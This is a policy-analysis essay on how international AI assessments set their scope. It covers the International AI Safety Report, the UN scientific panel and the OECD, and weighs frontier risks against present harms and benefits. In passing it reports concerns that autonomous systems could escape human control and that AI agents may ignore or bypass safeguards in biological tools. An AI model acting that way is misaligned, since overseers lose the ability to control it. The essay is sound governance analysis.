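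The lists also do not weigh benefits against risks. Inequality appears under both, because AI could reduce it or make it worse depending on how widely countries share the gains. The summary cites estimates that AI will add between 1% and 7% to world output by 2033, with a speculative tenfold increase over decades if developers build artificial general intelligence. Such a wide range does little to help a government decide how much risk to accept.

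The UN panel promises a "balanced" analysis in its executive summary, but it defines this as evaluating data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism, not as giving equal space. The panel also says its coverage is not complete, as the UK officials did in 2023 and Bengio did in 2025. A subject's absence from any of these documents is therefore weak evidence that the writers thought it unimportant.

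### What Bengio's team cut in 2026

The 2025 Safety Report had thirteen chapters that each covered a particular risk, and the 2026 edition has eight. The 2026 edition drops the chapters on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research and development. Those six chapters had filled 38 of 87 pages. It adds one on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own decisions. The part on managing risks also no longer has a chapter on technical methods for protecting privacy.

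According to a footnote, the scope is narrower than before. The footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the earlier edition covered, but leaves out market concentration and the research divide. The list is accurate because it begins with "such as", but anyone who relies on it will underestimate the change. In one of the forewords, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, writes that the edition reviews effects on the concentration of power. This could also lead readers to underestimate the change, because the edition has no chapter on that subject.

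In his foreword, Bengio presents the narrower scope as one of several changes to make the report more useful and accessible. He gives consultation, high uncertainty at the frontier and the wish to complement other assessments as reasons for it. The statement of focus also appeals to the Bletchley Declaration. Some facts about the decision affect how convincing these reasons are.

The foreword does not name the people consulted or summarise their advice. The role of governments is also unclear. In 2024, Bengio thanked their nominees for helping to shape the scope, but the 2026 edition states that they "provided technical feedback only".

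The Safety Report's planning phase ran from February to July 2025, while diplomats in New York were still negotiating the UN panel's mandate. If the team settled the scope in those months, it was relying on a panel that did not yet exist. The panel's preliminary report came out five months after the Safety Report.

The stated reasons also do not explain why the team kept jobs and dropped the environment. The UN panel covers both, so complementing its work would have allowed the team to leave out either. The panel also lists both among the subjects with serious gaps in the evidence, so uncertainty is not a reason to treat them differently. The focus on risks that arise at the frontier does not explain the choice either, because training larger models uses more computing power and therefore more energy. The team may have had good reasons, but it does not give them in the foreword or the statement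 of scope.

Page counts suggest that the team used the narrower scope to produce a shorter report. The seven risk chapters it kept went from 49 pages to 44 in total. The labour market chapter shrank from nine pages to five, while the chapter on influence and manipulation grew from five to seven. Page counts are a rough measure, because layouts differ and a short chapter can be rigorous. The part on managing risks takes up a larger share of the report than before and has a new chapter on how societies can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI.

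The team probably still cared about bias and the environment despite the cuts, since Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, which covers both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who advised on both editions of the Safety Report, are also on the panel.

### Briefs and reports still to come

The contents of these assessments will keep changing. At the June 2024 meeting, the OECD group's co-chairs proposed following the broad lists with detailed studies of single topics, such as AI agents, risk thresholds, invasive surveillance, and members' disagreements about loss of control. According to Schönstein's account in OECD (2025), the group worked through more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policies in its first year.

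The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its next annual report for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. Possible subjects for the panel's thematic briefs include the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and the use of AI in space, courts and financial markets. A brief on the environment could restore some of the detail dropped from the Safety Report.

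Governments may also get more influence over the choice of subjects than the resolution gives them, because the panel's members have said they are ready to take on new tasks that member states set.

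## The case for limiting an assessment to frontier systems and severe risks

Supporters of a narrow assessment argue that expert reports are more useful for some AI risks than for others. Risks from the newest models are unfamiliar and change quickly, and a few of them could kill many people or be irreversible. Bias, privacy and jobs already have their own researchers and institutions. They conclude that a team with one year and limited pages should concentrate on frontier systems.

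No single document makes the whole argument. UK officials supplied the points about severity and the division of labour in 2023, and the 2026 Safety Report added the point about thin evidence when it narrowed its scope. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, makes the fullest case for taking the worst outcomes seriously. The paper is about research budgets and regulation, so citing it in support of a narrow assessment extends its argument.

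### Limiting the systems and limiting the harms

An assessment can be narrow in the kinds of AI it covers or in the kinds of harm. The 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues treats these separately, limiting the systems to general-purpose AI under "scope" and the harms to emerging risks under "focus".

An assessment can limit which systems it covers without limiting which harms it covers. The 2025 edition covered only general-purpose AI but included chapters on copyright and the environment. One argument for this approach is that the same technology causes all these harms, so experts who understand how developers build the models can help explain each of them.

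An assessment can also limit which harms it covers without limiting which systems. An assessment of everything in AI that might cause mass death would leave out copyright, but it would have to examine specialised biology software alongside chatbots. None of the five documents compared earlier takes this form, though the declaration governments made at Bletchley comes close to the idea, since its definition of the frontier includes "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm.

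The 2026 edition restricts which systems it covers more strictly than which harms. It does not require emerging risks to be severe, so it covers scams, fewer openings for junior writers, and companion apps that may leave some users lonelier. Someone who wanted an assessment of catastrophic risk alone would find it too broad.

### Whether a synthesis adds most at the frontier

Bengio's team focuses on emerging risks because policymakers have the least information about them. Frontier capabilities also advance quickly. At the end of 2024, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person up to ten minutes. A year later, they could do so for some tasks that take about half an hour. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for rules on the most capable models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) add that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and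 that developers may fail to detect them before release.

The changing evidence on biological weapons supports this premise. In October 2023, *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit (1-2 Nov 2023)* (Caetano and Simpson-Young, 2023) defended the Bletchley summit's narrow agenda and described frontier models as "proven to be capable of helping non-experts cause a pandemic". Seven months later, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), to which 75 experts contributed, found no strong evidence that current systems posed this risk. The few available studies did not clearly show that AI helped people more than an internet search.

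By January 2025 one company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. The 2026 edition describes a study in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks, although earlier studies had found little or no effect. Regular syntheses can correct both overconfident and outdated conclusions. A government that relied on the Gradient Institute in 2023 would have been more certain than the evidence allowed, and one that still relied on the interim report in 2026 would have missed important findings.

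But in the 2025 edition, Bengio also reported that evidence of bias in general-purpose AI had increased since the interim report and that researchers had found subtler forms of it. He reported only "modest" advances in the capabilities relevant to loss of control. If new evidence is the test for inclusion, bias had at least as strong a case for a chapter in 2026 as loss of control.

A defender of the narrower scope can answer that expert disagreement matters more than new evidence. Experts broadly agree that AI systems can be biased, but they disagree about loss of control, which some find implausible and others likely, and a minister needs help to understand why. This is a good reason to cover loss of control, but it explains less well why the 2026 edition kept scams and sexual deepfakes, whose occurrence it describes as well documented.

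### Severity and irreversible harm

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. If governments take precautions that prove unnecessary, they lose some money and progress, but they can relax the rules. If highly capable autonomous systems escape control, people may be unable to intervene. They also note that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warn that decades could be too long for AI. To limit the losses from unnecessary precautions, they propose rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and loosen if progress slows.

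Caetano and Simpson-Young expect an AI catastrophe to cause a backlash like the one that devastated the nuclear industry after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That backlash would deprive people of AI's benefits, so even a government that cares mainly about economic growth has a reason to study the worst cases.

Critics can object that this comparison depends on how likely the disaster is, which nobody can measure. However unlikely a disaster is, it will outweigh any documented harm if it is imagined to be large enough. The UK government acknowledged in its 2023 discussion paper that some experts thought losing control of AI very unlikely, and that some believed discussing it distracted from present harms.

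The objection is a stronger argument against costly regulation than against an assessment, because an assessment can describe an unlikely disaster in one chapter and state how unlikely it seems. The objection also applies to some severe risks more than others. Researchers can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, for example, but they have no comparable test for the chance that humanity loses control of AI.

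The larger gap in the argument is that severity justifies including catastrophic risks but does not by itself justify excluding anything else. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues write that discrimination and misinformation are already evident, and that dealing with ongoing and emerging harms is "not a question of either/or", partly because they often share causes and solutions. Anderljung and colleagues similarly call for urgent action on the risks of current systems and describe frontier rules as one part of a broader policy. To justify leaving subjects out, a supporter of the narrow scope also has to show that the assessment team lacks the capacity to cover them or that someone else will.

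### Time, depth and the work of others

UK officials' claim that others would cover the excluded topics met immediate resistance. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper the officials had pointed to "makes no regulatory changes", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Supporters of a narrow assessment can answer that they rely on other researchers to gather evidence, which requires no new law.

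The interim report had to be finished in about six months. Leaving out task-specific systems seems to have made that deadline manageable, and the team met it even though the report covered a long list of harms.

There is little sign that cutting the list of harms sped up the 2026 edition. Both full editions came out about two months after their evidence cut-off dates. Drafts of both went to government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups, and those reviews probably take about as long for a short report as for a long one.

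The gain in depth is harder to judge. The number of contributors rose from 96 to more than 100 while the number of subjects fell, so each subject could in principle get more expert attention, but the remaining chapters became shorter overall. The clearest additions are the OECD's scenarios for 2030 and forecasts of AI capabilities that the team developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Both help readers understand every risk in the report, and the team could have added them to a broader edition too, though that would have meant a longer text or more work.

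### The objection that "frontier" is a moving target

In July 2023 Andrew Strait, then associate director of Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that excluded models already in use from rules and scrutiny.

The definitions in use that month gave him good grounds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had just founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition covers no product already on sale. Infosecurity Magazine reported that critics suspected the companies of wanting to delay regulation and keep their current products out of it.

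Anderljung's group, which included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, instead defined frontier models by their potential danger. The definition covers highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The group thought that models in public use did not yet seem to have such capabilities, so this definition, too, mainly concerned the next generation.

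The UK government then chose the words "match or exceed", which brought the best existing models into scope. Supporters of the summit still disagreed about what "frontier AI" covered. In October 2023 British officials gave the models behind ChatGPT as an example. The same month, Caetano and Simpson-Young wrote that ChatGPT did not qualify, even with GPT-4, because its models were neither capable nor dangerous enough. Their example of a frontier model was an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had never released.

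A fixed definition would cause the opposite problem. Anderljung and colleagues considered rules that would cover any broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers can check in advance whether a model will exceed that threshold. But training methods improve, so the same amount of computing power produces more capable models each year, and in time dangerous ones would fall below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering it as models improved, so the definition would no longer be fixed, and they accepted that frontier AI is "a dynamic category".

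Strait was mainly worried about regulation, where a company escapes a duty if its product falls outside the definition. An assessment imposes no duties, so a system outside its definition only gets less attention. The Safety Report still has this weakness because it concentrates on the most capable systems of the day, and a model can drop out of that group when a better one appears, even if millions of people still use it. But it also discusses harms from older and smaller models, particularly open-weight ones, which developers cannot recall after release. The objection is therefore weaker against the Safety Report than against the proposals of 2023.

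### Dangerous systems that do only one task

Limiting an assessment to general-purpose AI would exclude specialised biology tools, which researchers train on biological data and use to analyse or design things such as proteins. These tools can speed up the search for medicines, but some could also help someone make a toxin or a virus more harmful. If the reason for a narrow assessment is to focus on severe risks, it makes little sense to leave those tools out.

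Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that the concern is more than theoretical. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a research institute, rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. About three-fifths of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. These figures do not show how often anyone has tried to misuse the tools. Many of the tools' designs fail in the laboratory, and researchers do not know how much the tools would help a novice.

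The UK government recognised the difficulty from the start and let the summit discuss narrow AI with dangerous capabilities. This concedes to the critics that a system's type is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is.

The Safety Report's authors bring these tools in without giving up their limit on systems. They have two ways to do it:

- They count adaptable biological models such as AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, as the interim report already did.
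- They treat a more specialised tool as something that a general-purpose AI agent can use. Agents can now operate some of these tools, so people can give instructions in ordinary language and need less training.

The 2026 report also discusses some narrower tools that its stated limit would normally exclude, including software built to design toxins. It seems to include them because the harm they could cause is severe. This is sensible, but it shows that the limit on systems does not settle every case.

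Anderljung's group proposed special rules for frontier models because their abilities can surprise the people who build them. It left out dangerous task-specific models because someone who builds a model to find more toxic compounds, for example, intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so existing laws or targeted new ones fit better. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, likewise expect biological tools to need different measures from frontier models. This is a good argument for separate rules but a poor one for leaving the tools out of an assessment, because a government has to understand both dangers before it can choose rules for either.

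Treating AI agents and biological tools separately has become harder to defend as agents have improved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concludes that the two together may create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone, and that testers could miss these risks by examining each separately. It also warns that safeguards inside a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or bypass them. The Forum's members develop frontier systems, so they have some interest in sharing responsibility with the makers of biological tools. But the finding also implies more testing of their own products, which makes it more credible.

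The limit still excludes other task-specific systems. The 2025 edition lists car crashes, harmful medical recommendations and lethal autonomous weapons among the risks it leaves out. Omitting the weapons is the hardest choice to reconcile with a case for narrowness based on severity, because they are designed to kill. Only the division of labour, or a mandate that excludes military matters, can justify it.

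The limit is also used outside the Safety Report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed priorities for technical safety research. It borrows the Safety Report's definition of AI systems, so it does not cover self-driving cars.

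## The case for putting present harms and all AI systems at the centre

Trade unions, human rights groups and many researchers would start with cases such as self-driving car crashes and biased hiring software, which are side issues for an assessment of frontier AI. They hold that public evidence should first serve people whom AI already harms, and that much of the harm comes from ordinary software, such as a program that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims as suspicious. They also argue that the choice of topic determines who counts as an expert. The companies that build frontier models know most about them, but a union official may know more than an AI developer about automated dismissals.

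### The open letter of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, coordinated it with Connected by Data and Open Rights Group, which campaign on data and digital rights. The signatories listed by the TUC include Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Consumers International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects. Union federations also signed, including the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the UK's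 AI Council, signed too.

The signatories called the summit a closed-door event that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harm were employers using algorithms to fire people, lenders profiling applicants by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and discredited predictive policing. They also said that small businesses and artists lose out as a few technology companies gain power.

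They asked for the communities most exposed to AI to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not mention a scientific report, which governments announced only three days later. Applying the letter to assessments therefore goes only a little beyond what they asked for, because the same government commissioned the report with the same focus on frontier AI.

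Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023) reproduces a written answer of 26 October from Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, to Frances O'Grady, a former head of the TUC. She had asked whether the summit would address hiring, firing and surveillance at work. Camrose replied that the summit was "not focused on" the labour market and workers' rights but that the government took these risks extremely seriously. He pointed to the white paper and to existing discrimination law. He did not answer her question about inviting a TUC representative.

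Sunak explained the priority in a speech the same day. He said existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over yet, but the consequences would be very serious if it materialised. He also asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. That is a fair question about future models, but a weaker reason to delay regulating loan profiling or predictive policing, which researchers and regulators had studied for years.

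A week after the summit, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned two of the summit's organisers (transcript in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Emran Mian, a senior official, said people had "massively oversold" the split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about existential risk. Civil society had attended, he said, and companies also worked on bias.

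The attendance list partly supports Mian. The UK government had confirmed places for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and the AI Now Institute, which had signed the letter. But these are research and advocacy organisations, so their presence does not answer the complaint by Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, that unions lacked proper representation.

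### Demands from inside Bletchley and after it

Some of the groups that did attend the summit made much the same case. On 1 November they issued a joint statement, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Civil society attendees of the AI Safety Summit urge prioritising regulation* (2023) introduces as a call to address well-established harms instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models. In the AI Now Institute's version, the attendees wrote of "a decade's worth of evidence" on discrimination, privacy and security lapses, competition and informational harms. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first and then add new rules where needed.

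A defender of a narrow assessment could accept all of this and still leave bias out, because if the evidence is already strong, a government may need inspectors more than another review of the literature. The best reply is that the evidence is scattered across court cases, audits and journals in several disciplines, and a ministry with few specialists cannot put it together for itself. An assessment would also show where the decade of evidence is thin, most obviously outside rich, English-speaking countries.

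Campaigners made similar demands elsewhere. Amnesty International (2023) warned the UK against letting "speculative discourses" guide the summit at the expense of people whose rights AI systems were already harming. Damini Satija, who led its work on algorithmic accountability, noted that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to catch benefit fraudsters. The example matters because the governments that commission the assessments may also cause harm with AI.

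At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Eric Manzi of the International Trade Union Confederation stressed the need to protect workers and involve them in decisions, according to Scoop's *AI Action Summit*. He treated digital change as inevitable but its outcomes as open. The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures founded by Nelson Mandela, wrote in a declaration on AI that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". They cited surveillance, discrimination and data centres' use of electricity and water, and said that the UN had an essential role.

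### Who counts as an expert

Two months before the summit, Matt Davies and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* (2023) that the ranking of harms depends on the answer to "safety for whom, and from what?" Pornographic deepfakes mostly hurt women, and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly affect low-income workers in the Global South. If those people have no part in setting the agenda, the experts may rank the harms wrongly without noticing. Davies and Birtwistle wanted civil society organisations to have a formal role in making or scrutinising policy.

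Technical vocabulary can also exclude people. Mary Towers, who works on employment rights at the TUC, told the Royal Academy of Engineering that defining frontier AI was "quite a distant and technical question" for unions. A debate that begins with that definition favours people who can discuss computing power and model capabilities.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told the Commons committee that the government had asked countries to nominate experts for the Safety Report who had no big commercial interests, and that it expected mostly academics. This limits the companies' involvement but does not bring in the people affected by AI.

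Someone who lost a job to faulty software can explain what happened and which questions nobody asked, but finding out how often it happens takes research. The most workable approach is probably to involve affected people in choosing the questions and let researchers weigh the evidence. Connected by Data tried something similar during the summit week. According to its *Data Policy Digest* (2023), 11 members of the public followed events at the AI Fringe, a parallel programme of public discussions, and then agreed on seven recommendations. A group that small cannot speak for everyone, but it can raise subjects that specialists have missed.

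### Bias, privacy and copyright as subjects of assessment

Clifford described a simple demonstration at the summit of how researchers detect bias. The AI Safety Institute, the British government's new testing body, changed the cues that a language model received about a person's social class. When the cues suggested that the person was working class, the model gave less ambitious advice.

In tests like this, researchers change one detail about the person, keep the rest of the request the same and compare the answers. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they have to repeat the request many times and look for a consistent gap. Clifford gave the committee no figures, so the demonstration indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

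People who get worse advice from a chatbot cannot know it, because each user sees only one answer. This complicates the idea that present harms fall on identifiable people. A worker can often tell that a company has dismissed her, but not that a chatbot would have suggested a better career to someone else. This harm can be detected only by comparing many answers, which strengthens the case for public evidence. It also comes from the general-purpose models that a frontier assessment already covers.

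The 2025 Safety Report found, in its chapter on bias, that general-purpose systems often show bias by race, gender, culture, age, disability and political opinion. This bias can lead to unequal access to resources and the neglect of some groups and viewpoints. Methods for reducing it were improving, but developers had to trade them off against goals such as accuracy and privacy.

The privacy chapter in the same edition was more cautious. It described how a model can leak sensitive information from its training data or its users, and how malicious users can exploit AI to violate someone's privacy, but it reported finding no evidence of widespread privacy violations linked to general-purpose AI. So the evidence is not equally strong for all the subjects that campaigners group together as present harms, and an assessment can help by separating them.

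The authors linked copyright to safety. The law on training data differs between countries and is often unsettled, which gives companies a reason to disclose less about the data they use. This makes it harder for outside researchers to study the models' safety.

Bengio's team dropped the three chapters in 2026, so readers got no follow-up to what those chapters had reported in 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones described then, and updated chapters could have shown whether the subtler forms of bias had become more or less common. The UN panel's shorter coverage fills only part of the gap, and least of all on copyright.

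Infosecurity Magazine reported that Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested five priorities missing from the Bletchley agenda: misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and risks to creators of intellectual property. General-purpose AI can raise all five issues, so an assessment need not include task-specific systems to cover them.

### Harm that arises from the whole system

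Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objects to what the 2025 Safety Report studies, so a longer list of harms would not resolve the objection. Dobbe's response to the report, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), applies the methods of system safety, a discipline that has dealt with software in dangerous settings for decades. The engineer Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, defines system safety as the management of hazards through analysis, design and management procedures.

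The central idea is that safety belongs to a whole system, which includes the software, the people who operate it, their instructions and the organisation around them, whereas engineers can measure reliability in a single part. Dobbe gives examples to show that safety and reliability can each exist without the other. Facial recognition can be very accurate and still be dangerous when someone uses it to persecute a group. Flying can remain safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

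Dobbe finds several weaknesses in the Safety Report from this point of view:

- Its glossary defines a system as one or more models plus components such as an interface or a content filter. The definition leaves out the user and the organisation, and with them remedies such as training requirements or a ban on some uses.
- It classes bias and unreliability as causes of unintended harm. But once developers know about a fault, they can foresee the harm, and Dobbe thinks responsibility should then pass to them and to the organisations that deploy the system.
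- It concentrates on technical ways to reduce risk, although its own authors conclude that these have serious limitations.
- Its authors list risks without explaining how they chose them or what might be missing.

Dobbe concludes from this that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. A model that can do almost anything has no specific setting for which engineers could design safety measures. Dobbe suggests that simpler tools may be the more logical choice for dangerous settings.

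That suggestion is a strong argument for covering all AI. A hospital choosing between a chatbot and a small diagnostic program needs evidence about both, but an assessment limited to general-purpose AI can cover only the chatbot's risks.

The rest of the critique applies to broad and narrow assessments alike, because a chapter on bias can focus on models as much as a chapter on weapons does. The test with social class cues, for instance, measures a model's answers but doesn't measure whether a school uses the model for careers advice or whether a teacher checks the results. Similarly, whether a model's instructions lead to a biological attack depends partly on laboratories and suppliers.

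Bengio's team could reply that one model may serve millions of people in thousands of settings, which nobody can study one by one, and that testing the model provides a common starting point for all of them. In 2025 the team also accepted much of Dobbe's argument, as Dobbe acknowledges. They described system safety methods, warned that tests miss hazards because conditions differ from the real world, and discussed how competition pushes companies to neglect risk. The chapter on societal resilience that the team added in 2026 also brings the report closer to Dobbe's position.

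### The people missing from the UN panel's definition

The UN panel has a broader mandate, but Eryk Salvaggio, a writer for Tech Policy Press, accuses it of a similar omission. His *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) traces the definition of AI through four documents.

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Both phrases imply that people make choices about the system. In 2023 the OECD removed both and referred to "explicit or implicit objectives". EU legislators kept the new wording on objectives in the AI Act but restored "designed to operate". In July 2026 the UN panel described AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Its definition mentions neither design nor objectives and, according to Salvaggio, describes data as if it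 were experience.

Salvaggio worries that governments will adopt the definition and overlook the developers. Describing AI as a system that learns and acts can lead readers to ask how to control it, when it may be more useful to ask who decided to release it. Salvaggio links the wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk, because people who fear AI and people who sell it both tend to present the technology as an independent actor.

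The criticism of the wording is accurate, but the consequences are less certain. The EU definition also lacks "human-defined", yet separate articles of the AI Act place duties on the companies that provide AI systems. The change to "implicit objectives" has a plausible technical reason, since a system can pick up goals from its training data that nobody wrote down. Salvaggio also quotes a finding from the panel's own report that the "primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". The panel's members evidently took the developers' role into account, although someone who reads only the definition might miss it.

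In the 2027 report, the panel could add a clause about the people who set a system's purposes. This would take almost no work and would not change the scope.

### Whether "all AI" is small enough to assess

Davies and Birtwistle sort the harms of AI into four groups. Accidental harms include car crashes and discrimination in sifting job applications. Misuse includes deliberate misinformation. Supply chain harms, such as poor labour practices and environmental damage, come from making AI. Structural harms change society as a whole, as when a few companies gain too much power. They argue that all four could fall under AI safety, because safety in medicine, food and air travel also protects public trust and other things people value.

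The comparison also suggests a difficulty, because separate bodies of experts oversee medicines, food and aircraft, and each uses its own kind of evidence. An assessment of all four groups of harm would need specialists in road safety, employment law, mining and competition policy, as well as in AI. The UN panel's first report covered so much that it had room for only a few findings on most subjects. Later reports can go deeper, but 40 experts cannot cover every use of AI in detail every year.

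The two parts of the position are also in tension, because including every AI system widens the subject while starting from documented harm to people narrows it. A strict test of documented harm would include biased hiring software but exclude some of the structural harms that campaigners care about. Davies and Birtwistle themselves list mass unemployment among the harms that are difficult or impossible to prove in advance.

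Their research suggests a better way to limit the subject. They found that risk depends closely on where people use a system and does not simply grow with its technical capabilities. Assessors could therefore organise the work by setting. In a chapter on hiring, for example, they could examine all the AI that employers use to hire staff, from simple scoring programs to chatbots, and a specialist on hiring could judge the whole chapter. The UN panel could do this through its thematic briefs, one setting at a time, as long as it chose the settings openly.

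### Rejecting catastrophic risk or only its priority

Most advocates of this position do not ask governments to stop studying catastrophic risk. Before the summit, Towers said that the TUC objected to work on hypothetical future risks only if it came at the expense of addressing existing harms. Davies and Birtwistle welcomed public investment in understanding the most advanced systems. They argued that the choice was not "zero-sum", because testing before release and clear accountability would help with many kinds of risk. Whether attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to another depends on evidence about funding, news coverage and policy.

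Salvaggio is more hostile, arguing that warnings about existential risk are free advertising for AI companies because they make the product seem powerful. That may well be true, but a warning that helps a company's sales can still be correct.

The open letter argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which is a stronger claim than that both kinds of work matter. The claim is convincing for some risks. A regulator that can make a company open its hiring software to inspection will be better prepared to inspect a more dangerous system.

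This argument is less convincing for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Clifford told the committee that private companies cannot adequately test for some national security risks because they lack knowledge of the most extreme threats. Experts in workplace discrimination also lack that knowledge. The signatories' 2023 description of frontier risks as "remote" is also out of date, since tests have now found AI giving substantial help on stand-ins for weapons-related tasks.

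Clifford accepted that bias was a safety risk and rejected the contrast between short-term and long-term dangers. But he told the committee that governments still disagreed about whether discrimination and unequal economic effects counted as AI safety issues, and he expected "fierce international debate" on the question.

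## The case for assessing benefits together with risks

Campaigners focused on present harms and researchers focused on catastrophic risk both want assessments of what goes wrong with AI. Governments also have to make decisions about AI that works, such as whether to buy a screening tool for rural clinics or allow chatbots in schools. Supporters of a joint assessment argue that, on these questions, evidence about harms alone misleads governments as much as evidence about benefits alone. The OECD's expert group took this approach, and UN member states included opportunities in their panel's mandate. Bengio's team left benefits out of the Safety Report for defensible reasons.

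### Why evidence about harms alone can mislead

A proposal to ban generative AI for children shows why benefits should be assessed together with risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that companion chatbots can encourage suicidal thinking in vulnerable users and that AI toys may affect children's emotional development. But it also says that a complete ban for minors would block useful applications in education and healthcare, and would do nothing for adults. A minister who read only the warnings would underestimate what children would lose under a ban.

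A rule that blocks a useful tool can also harm people, though nobody can identify them. For example, an incident database does not record a patient whose illness went undetected because the clinic lacked diagnostic software.

The loss may be greatest in poorer countries, where people often have no specialist to consult instead of an AI tool. The UN panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded well to an application that gives clinical support in Kinyarwanda, and that studies in Kenya found better outcomes with similar support in English. It also cites evidence from 12 countries that households eat better when early warnings trigger help, such as cash payments, before a food crisis. That evidence is less direct, because the money may matter more than the forecasting software. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General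 Guterres said that AI, used well, "could be the most powerful engine for development".

Poorer countries are also disproportionately vulnerable to misuse, according to the panel, because they have fewer resources to respond. This is a reason to study both benefits and harms closely, but it doesn't justify a more optimistic assessment.

The OECD lists benefits beside risks partly for practical reasons. According to an OECD article, the co-chairs said when they launched the expert group that AI could reduce inequality and poverty or worsen them. Policy helps determine which outcome a country gets. In its summary of the 2024 paper, the OECD attaches conditions to several benefits. For example, AI improves jobs if employers do not use it for intrusive monitoring. A government with only a list of risks would know what to prevent, but not what it could aim for. The OECD also argues that governments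 should look ahead early, because some trends become hard to reverse.

Supporters of joint assessment also claim that many governments will not back a body that reports only on dangers. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee for the interim Safety Report, made a similar point, warning that policymakers would discount the report because it was so negative.

The evidence is mixed on whether governments that want AI's benefits will support an assessment that covers only risks. Thirty countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia, nominated experts for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, although it dealt only with risks. Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, then the French and British ministers responsible for AI, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" in their foreword to that edition. They welcomed a report on its risks because they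 thought people would not adopt AI without safety. In the 2026 edition, also by Bengio and colleagues, India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. So some governments that want the benefits have been willing to support a report on risks. But most UN members have never had to decide whether to support one, since the nominees came mainly from countries invited to the Bletchley summit.

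### The case for a report on risks alone

In 2025 Bengio wrote that the report "does not aim to comprehensively assess all possible societal impacts" of general-purpose AI, and that the benefits "are beyond this report's scope".

The executive summary of the 2026 edition has one short paragraph on benefits. Bengio and colleagues write that people already use AI systems to good effect in healthcare, research and education, though at very uneven rates around the world, and that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. They do not name a tool or give a figure for any gain. They say a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". But a proportionate response also depends on the downsides of a precaution, including any lost benefits.

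A defender of the risks-only report can compare it to a drug-safety review. Reviewers who collect reports of side effects do not repeat the trials that showed the drug works, and nobody accuses them of bias against medicine. A narrow task also makes it easier to choose the right experts.

Makers of AI diagnostic software usually have to satisfy a medical regulator, so a safety reviewer can rely on someone else having examined the benefit. A reviewer can't assume this for chatbots, because developers can release one without showing that it helps anybody. The UN panel notes that general-purpose AI lacks even the standardised independent safety testing that drugs and aircraft go through.

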